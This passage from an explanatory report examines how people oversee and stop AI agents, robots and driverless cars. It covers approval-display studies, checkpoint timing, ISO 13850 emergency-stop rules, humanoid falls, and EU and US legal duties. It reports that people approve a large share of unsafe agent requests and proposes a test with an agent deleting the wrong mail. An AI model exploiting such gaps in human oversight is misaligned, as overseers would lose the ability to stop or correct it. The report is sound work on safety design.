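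Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
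| The same facts, with the overall consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence statement may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with the short description. They would probably do worse in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rare and people don't expect them.

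Clearer displays can also make people overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier test with the standard display, the log misled one participant into believing that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart when it had added only two.

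In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when an agent should pause for a person to check its work so that the whole task takes the least time. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), and a person who checks only at the end may have to redo nearly everything. They tried the schedule on 48 people. Tasks took 13.5 per cent less time than with a single check at the end, and 81 per cent of the participants preferred the schedule. The pauses saved the most time when the mistake came early and slightly lengthened the task when it came late. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, ten steps would succeed about 90 per cent of the time, so fewer pauses will save time as agents improve.

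Yang and colleagues tested control most directly. Their display showed what should change, what should stay the same and what the applications currently contained, with buttons for pausing and for returning to a checkpoint. Thirty-seven people used both this display and an ordinary chat window to supervise an agent whose runs had been recorded in advance. They rated their ability to stop and redirect the agent at 5.7 out of 7 with the new display and 4.4 with the chat. Eleven people rolled back changes with the display, compared with two in the chat. But when the researchers scored the interventions, 12 of 35 succeeded at the critical moment with each interface, so people felt more in control with the new display without intervening more successfully. The researchers treat the equal scores as a check that the recordings gave both interfaces the same opportunities.

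### Programmers are not typical users

People use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software engineering. Programmers can test an agent's work before releasing it and often keep earlier versions of their files. Someone whose agent has already sent an email can't test it first or go back to an earlier version. Programmers are also more likely to recognize a dangerous command, so the general public may catch less than the 13.6 per cent that Anthropic's testers caught.

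Participants in the user studies are only slightly closer to lay users. Yang and colleagues recruited mainly students and researchers, although 14 of the 35 who described their experience had used such an agent no more than twice. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, whose users include many people who have never written a program. Records from those apps would be more relevant here, but they still would not show whether a newcomer can stop an agent in time.

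A developer could find out with a test modeled on the defibrillator trials. The developer would give people who have never used the agent a copy of a mailbox, have the agent start deleting the wrong messages, and count how many are gone before each person stops it.

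## Emergency-stop standards and legal duties

Decades ago, factories made it easier for newcomers to know what to do with a machine by agreeing on what a stop control looks like. Engineers wrote these designs into technical standards, often after accidents. A standard records what a committee of experts accepted, which may not have been tested on untrained people. It becomes binding mainly when a law or a customer requires it.

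### What counts as an emergency stop

The main standard is ISO 13850, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It applies to all machines except those that people hold or operate by hand and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets these conditions, among others:

- A single human action triggers the stop.
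- It works at all times and overrides everything else in every mode, without disabling protective functions such as the release of a trapped person.
- The machine stays stopped until somebody deliberately resets the control, and the reset must not start the machine.
- Nobody should have to consider the consequences before using it.

Pushing the control column at Nagoya would have failed this standard, because it disconnected the autopilot in most modes but not in the active one. The X2's combination of three gamepad buttons hardly counts as a single action. In *Securing the Interface*, Ladkin (2010) proposed a broader version of the last condition, that no situation should require more reasoning for a safety decision than the person or machine can manage.

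A typical emergency stop is a mushroom-shaped button that locks down when pressed and pops up again when twisted. The previous edition, ISO (2006), required this mechanical latching and a manual reset. Because the button stays locked, an anxious second press does nothing, and anyone can see that the button is down.

The rule about resetting matters because the person who pressed the button may still be next to the machine. The University of Hertfordshire's *Releasing the emergency stop*, a guide to a laboratory robot, warns that after a reset the robot may immediately set off towards its old destination. The second design of the hypothetical delivery robot had the same flaw.

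Latching makes needless stops in public more disruptive, because somebody has to release the button at the machine and staff cannot undo a prank remotely. The 30-second hold suggested for stationary driverless taxis would end without a manual reset, so it would not qualify as an emergency stop under ISO 13850.

The stop also has to work when other parts fail. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide by a maker of industrial switches, gives the minimum reliability as "performance level c" or an equivalent. Level c allows up to about three dangerous failures per million hours, so the stop function on a robot running 4,000 hours a year would have at most about a 1.2 per cent chance of failing dangerously each year. The maker of an ordinary phone app would find it very hard to show that the phone, the app and the wireless link together were that reliable.

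Even a reliable emergency stop is only a backup. ISO forbids manufacturers from using one in place of guards or other safeguards. This is consistent with Bainbridge's rule for failures that develop within seconds.

### Why a shared convention can replace training

Under ISO 13850, an emergency-stop button must be red and any background behind it yellow, as far as practicable. In a 2015 article for In Compliance Magazine, Geoffrey Peckham, the head of a safety-sign company, found the same rule in the international standard for machines' electrical equipment and in its American counterpart. The American standard also reserves red on yellow for emergency stops.

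This exclusivity allows a convention to replace training. A person who has learned what the colours mean on one machine can apply that knowledge to the next, even if the two machines have nothing else in common. But every exception makes the colours a less reliable guide. If a few robots used a red button on yellow to call a waiter, people would have to wonder what the button did on all the others.

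The standard advises against putting words or symbols on the button or its background. IDEC explains that someone who cannot read a label may hesitate, and expects people to recognize the colours faster than text. This is plausible, but the company cites no experiment. The colours also don't show bystanders that they are allowed to press the button. A separate sign could do so without cluttering it. Peckham recommends a sign near the button to help people find it, which is sensible, although his company has a commercial interest in signs. ISO registered such a sign in 2011, with a white symbol on a green square like those that mark emergency exits.

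According to the clauses that IDEC reproduces, hand-operated stops should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor, and the operator and "others who could need to actuate them" must be able to reach them without danger. Those others could include a diner or a passer-by. In practice the maker decides in its risk assessment who "could need" the control, and a maker who assumes that trained staff will always be present can leave everyone else out.

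These rules suit a machine that stays in one place. A low delivery robot may have no surface 0.6 metres above the ground. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* shows the button on the rear of a walking robot, where someone the robot is approaching can't reach it. *Care-O-bot 4 Safety* describes a robot with buttons on the front and back of its torso and a wireless one. Even a button on the chest is of little use if the robot is swinging its arms.

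A stop on a nearby wall would solve that problem, but people would need to know which robot it stopped. ISO 13850 uses the term "span of control" for the part of the machinery that a stop button controls. By default this is the whole machine, but if a maker divides the machine into several spans, each button's span must be identifiable at the button. OpenClaw's stop command would not meet this rule if the rule applied to software, because it leaves background programs running and its label doesn't indicate this.

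### Cutting the power or braking first

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop a machine. The table takes the description of each from Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* and the limits on its use from wenglor's *Stop Category*.

| Category | What happens | Suitable in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | Yes |
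| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | Yes |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | No |

A category 0 stop simply cuts the power, so it is a good choice when the control software may have failed. But a heavy saw blade can keep spinning for a long time after the power is cut. In a category 1 stop, the motor brakes the blade first, which may take only a second or two. Category 1 therefore often ends the danger sooner, provided the controls still work. Makers choose between the two by assessing the risks, as iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* explains.

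Mobile robots complicate the choice of stop category. ROBOTIS's *2.3 Emergency Stop Button* describes a robot whose motors stop at once but maintain their torque so that it does not slide down a slope. That sounds more like category 2, which is not meant for emergencies. The reason is sound, though, because ISO 13850 also forbids a stop that creates a new hazard, such as a robot rolling down a ramp. Brakes that hold without power would satisfy both rules, but they add weight and cost.

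A bystander also has to allow for the distance a robot travels while stopping. Rainbow Robotics tells users to assume up to about a metre on flat ground and possibly more on slopes or uneven floors. Someone who presses the button and immediately reaches for a child in front of the robot may do so while it is still moving.

### Robots that fall when they stop

A humanoid balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls when the power goes off. This undermines the principle that people should not have to think about the consequences before pressing an emergency stop, because a person next to a malfunctioning humanoid has to judge whether the fall would do more harm than the malfunction, and who the robot would land on.

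Locking the joints would not solve the problem. If a robot 1.3 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would reach the ground at about 6 metres per second (the square root of 3 × 9.8 × 1.3), or 22 kilometres per hour. A limp robot crumples and may land more gently, but people nearby can't predict where it will land.

A better stop would resemble category 1. The robot would step into a stable stance, crouch or sit down, and then cut the power. But this relies on the balancing software, which may be what failed. A designer could set a time limit after which the power goes off even if the robot hasn't sat down. The robot would also need to confirm the command with a light or a spoken word. Otherwise, the person who pressed the button would see it still moving and might think the stop had failed.

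No published ISO safety standard yet covers such a stop. According to the proposal for one on the website of the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the standard for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply in industrial settings.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in mid-2026. ISO's *Robotics* defines the standard's subject as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The standard covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it would not apply to a humanoid dancing among diners. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely by remote.

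A restaurant robot would fit better under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, which ISO is revising. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarizes a French trade guide that covers five ISO texts relevant to the safety of humanoid and legged robots. None had been published when the guide was written, although the new ISO 13482 had reached its final approval stage. The applicable standard depends on how people use the robot, so the same humanoid may come under different standards in a factory and in a shop.

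The standards published so far mostly cover what robots can do. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, reports on the first international standard for walking robots, which tests how well they handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. Under these standards, according to 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a humanoid should grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90 per cent of the time and be able to walk at 1 metre per second or more. The recommended maximum speed near people is 0.5 metres per second.

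That speed limit may help an untrained person more than many buttons would. A robot two metres away would take four seconds to reach someone, long enough for most people to step aside without any training. But the limit doesn't protect people from the robot's arms, which can hit someone while the robot is standing still.

In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a 2025 presentation from the standards body ASTM, Prather lists dynamic stability and interaction with untrained users among the risks that existing standards overlook. Research has not filled the gap either. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, with less attention to standards and social questions such as users' trust.

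Some makers say untrained people must be kept away from their machines or supervised. Hello Robot's *Safety Guide* requires close supervision of anyone near its research robot who has not read the safety information. Unlike a laboratory, a restaurant can't enforce this rule.

### The remote control that a robot kicked away

A video that spread in September 2026 shows a humanoid robot kicking a remote control out of an engineer's hand during a test in China. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed the robot, which was supposed to mimic human movements. The brief report *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes the kick to an apparent malfunction but does not mention whether the robot had another stop control or how the test ended.

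ISO 13850 addresses part of this problem. According to IDEC, it requires that if a portable or wireless control has an emergency stop, at least one more must be permanently available on the machine. A stop on the robot would have given the engineer a second option, though one within range of the robot's legs. It would also have helped anyone else in the room, since bystanders can't press a stop that only the operator holds.

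Portable stops can also mislead people. A disconnected handset may still have a bright red button, which is a false affordance because pressing it in an emergency does nothing. The standard therefore requires makers to distinguish active from inactive buttons, for example by having the button light up only when it works, or to store unused handsets properly.

A robot can also stop when its wireless emergency stop disconnects, as the laboratory robot at the University of Hertfordshire does. But a handset lying on the floor may still be connected. A control that the operator has to hold down, like the pedal in the typing experiment, would stop the robot as soon as the operator let go. Every accidental release would also stop the robot, so a humanoid would need a way to stop without falling.

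### A robot with published weak points

In July 2026, the Californian company Satyress published instructions on its website for disabling its own rescue robot, ThreeHalves. The robot, which is still under development, has four legs, a humanlike torso, a horned head and tool mounts that can hold a chainsaw. According to the Newsweek article *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026), the website calls the robot "more dangerous than it looks" and explains that piercing its shared air reservoirs makes it stop moving. Brakes and pin locks also immobilize it if a system fails.

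Air brakes on lorries work on the same principle, where air pressure holds the brakes off and losing it applies them. Лазовский, in *В США создают робота-кентавра с козлиной головой для самой опасной работы*, reports that all the robot's emergency-stop systems are mechanical and that damage to an air cylinder, for instance from a flying fragment, stops the robot at once. Software doesn't have to recognize the problem. Locking the legs also makes more sense on four legs than on two, because a four-legged machine is more likely to remain standing.

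The instructions include an escape route, which is to go indoors. The robot has difficulty with standard doorways and cannot turn round in some narrow corridors, and the company says it can fit larger horns to stop the robot from going through pedestrian doors at all. For a frightened person without tools, going indoors is much more practical than attacking an air tank beside a chainsaw, because it requires no contact with the robot and no permission from its owner.

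Even so, the published weak points are a poor substitute for an emergency-stop button. A stranger is unlikely to have read the company's website, and puncturing a pressurized tank can injure whoever does it. Newsweek also cautions that shooting a malfunctioning robot would not automatically be legal. The robot is not meant to be autonomous, and some people online suspect that it is an art project. It is still a useful example because anyone can learn how to disable it, whereas many makers put such information in a manual for operators.

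### Legal duties in Europe

Two European laws require stop functions, and both give them mainly to people with a defined role. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them and, where appropriate, interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. This suits humanoids better than a requirement to cut the power would, because a humanoid that lost power could fall onto a child.

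The button is for the people an organization assigns to oversee the system, and the Act requires them to have the necessary competence, training and authority, which a bystander by definition lacks. The duty covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, which would not normally include an agent that tidies someone's mailbox. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as hiring and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products, but the EU has moved to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

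Those changes do not delay the EU's Machinery Regulation, which, according to Le Fil Robotique, applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive but keeps its basic rule that most machines need emergency stops that people can easily identify, see and reach. For autonomous mobile machines, it adds the role of a supervisor, who can stop and restart the machine from a distance or move it to a safe position. The Regulation protects anyone in a danger zone, including bystanders, but mainly through the machine's design, and it gives them no controls of their own.

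The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015), a guidance paper on the old directive, shows how strictly regulators have interpreted the rule. It rejects a cheap type of stop switch with a hinged flap because the stop does not work if someone leaves the flap open. It also distinguishes emergency stops from light curtains and pressure mats, which halt a machine when they detect a person. A machine may need those devices too, but they do not replace the button. By the same reasoning, a driverless taxi's ability to stop for a person in front of it does not count as an emergency stop, although road vehicles come under separate laws.

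The paper mentions a proposed test of access, which would check whether a protective collar around the emergency-stop button gets in the way. Neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation requires makers to find out whether people who have never seen the machine can stop it.

### UN rules for drivers

UN Regulation 157 governs cars that drive themselves on certain roads until they ask the driver to take over. It took effect in January 2021 and applies in many countries, but not in the United States. Drivers must be able to override the automation by steering or by braking harder than it does. Overriding it by steering must take enough force to prevent accidental takeovers, such as those Perry and Ammari's drivers described.

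The Regulation also covers the accelerator, the pedal that mattered at Key Largo. Pressing it may override the automatic speed control, but the system must continue to meet its safety requirements, and a clear press triggers a request for the driver to take over. This rule was not written for the less advanced kind of system in the Tesla, but George McGee might have learned from a similar request that pressing the accelerator had changed what the car would do.

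These rules build on habits that drivers already have, so ordinary users need no special training. They do little to help a passenger whose driver has collapsed, and they do not require testing whether people with no experience of the system can override it.

### American rules for driverless cars

American rules focus on police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews. Since July 2026, a 2024 California law has required driverless-car companies to give emergency officials a dedicated telephone line. Each car must also have a two-way voice device so that officials beside it can talk to a remote operator. Officials can order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to pass the order to its cars.

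Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reported in October that California would penalize companies whose cars obstruct responders for more than 30 minutes. The 40-minute delay to an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout would exceed that limit, but the Waymo that blocked an ambulance in Austin for a couple of minutes would not. Most delays long enough to kill a patient whose heart has stopped would also fall under the limit. The fine gives companies a reason to avoid the longest obstructions, but it gives firefighters at the scene no new way to move the car.

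Texas also tightened its rules in 2026. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that companies will need a licence and an emergency response plan, and that the state will oversee their fleets more closely. Firefighters can learn from a plan whom to call and how to move a car, but it will help only those who have read it.

*Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes a bill in Congress, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, that would set national requirements. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced it after NHTSA's July letter to developers. The bill would require a 24-hour hotline that answers within 30 seconds. Authorities could order cars to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, and the cars would have to comply within two minutes. Companies would give responders a guide and a "rescue sheet" for their vehicles, which the public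 could also search. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum standards for how the cars must support responders, and companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

None of these American measures, as described, requires a company to test its controls on untrained people, although the FDA requires such tests for defibrillators sold over the counter. Even testing the controls on firefighters who had never encountered the company's car would be an improvement, because responders often have to act before they are trained on it.

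Ladkin proposed that each participant in a task should have an explicit procedure for every situation that can arise. Ladkin cites a study that modelled the German rules for dispatching trains by voice on lines without signals and found situations for which the rules specified no next step. The other omission in the American rules for driverless taxis is similar. An officer who sees a cat under a taxi has a number to call and a voice device to use, but the law doesn't require anyone to provide a procedure for a passer-by.

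California already requires most of the hardware such a procedure would need. A company could let anyone use the voice device on its cars, with a label explaining how. Response time would still be a problem. KitKat was under the Waymo for about 25 seconds, so an operator who took the full 30 seconds allowed by the federal bill would have answered too late, unless pressing the call button also kept the car from moving.
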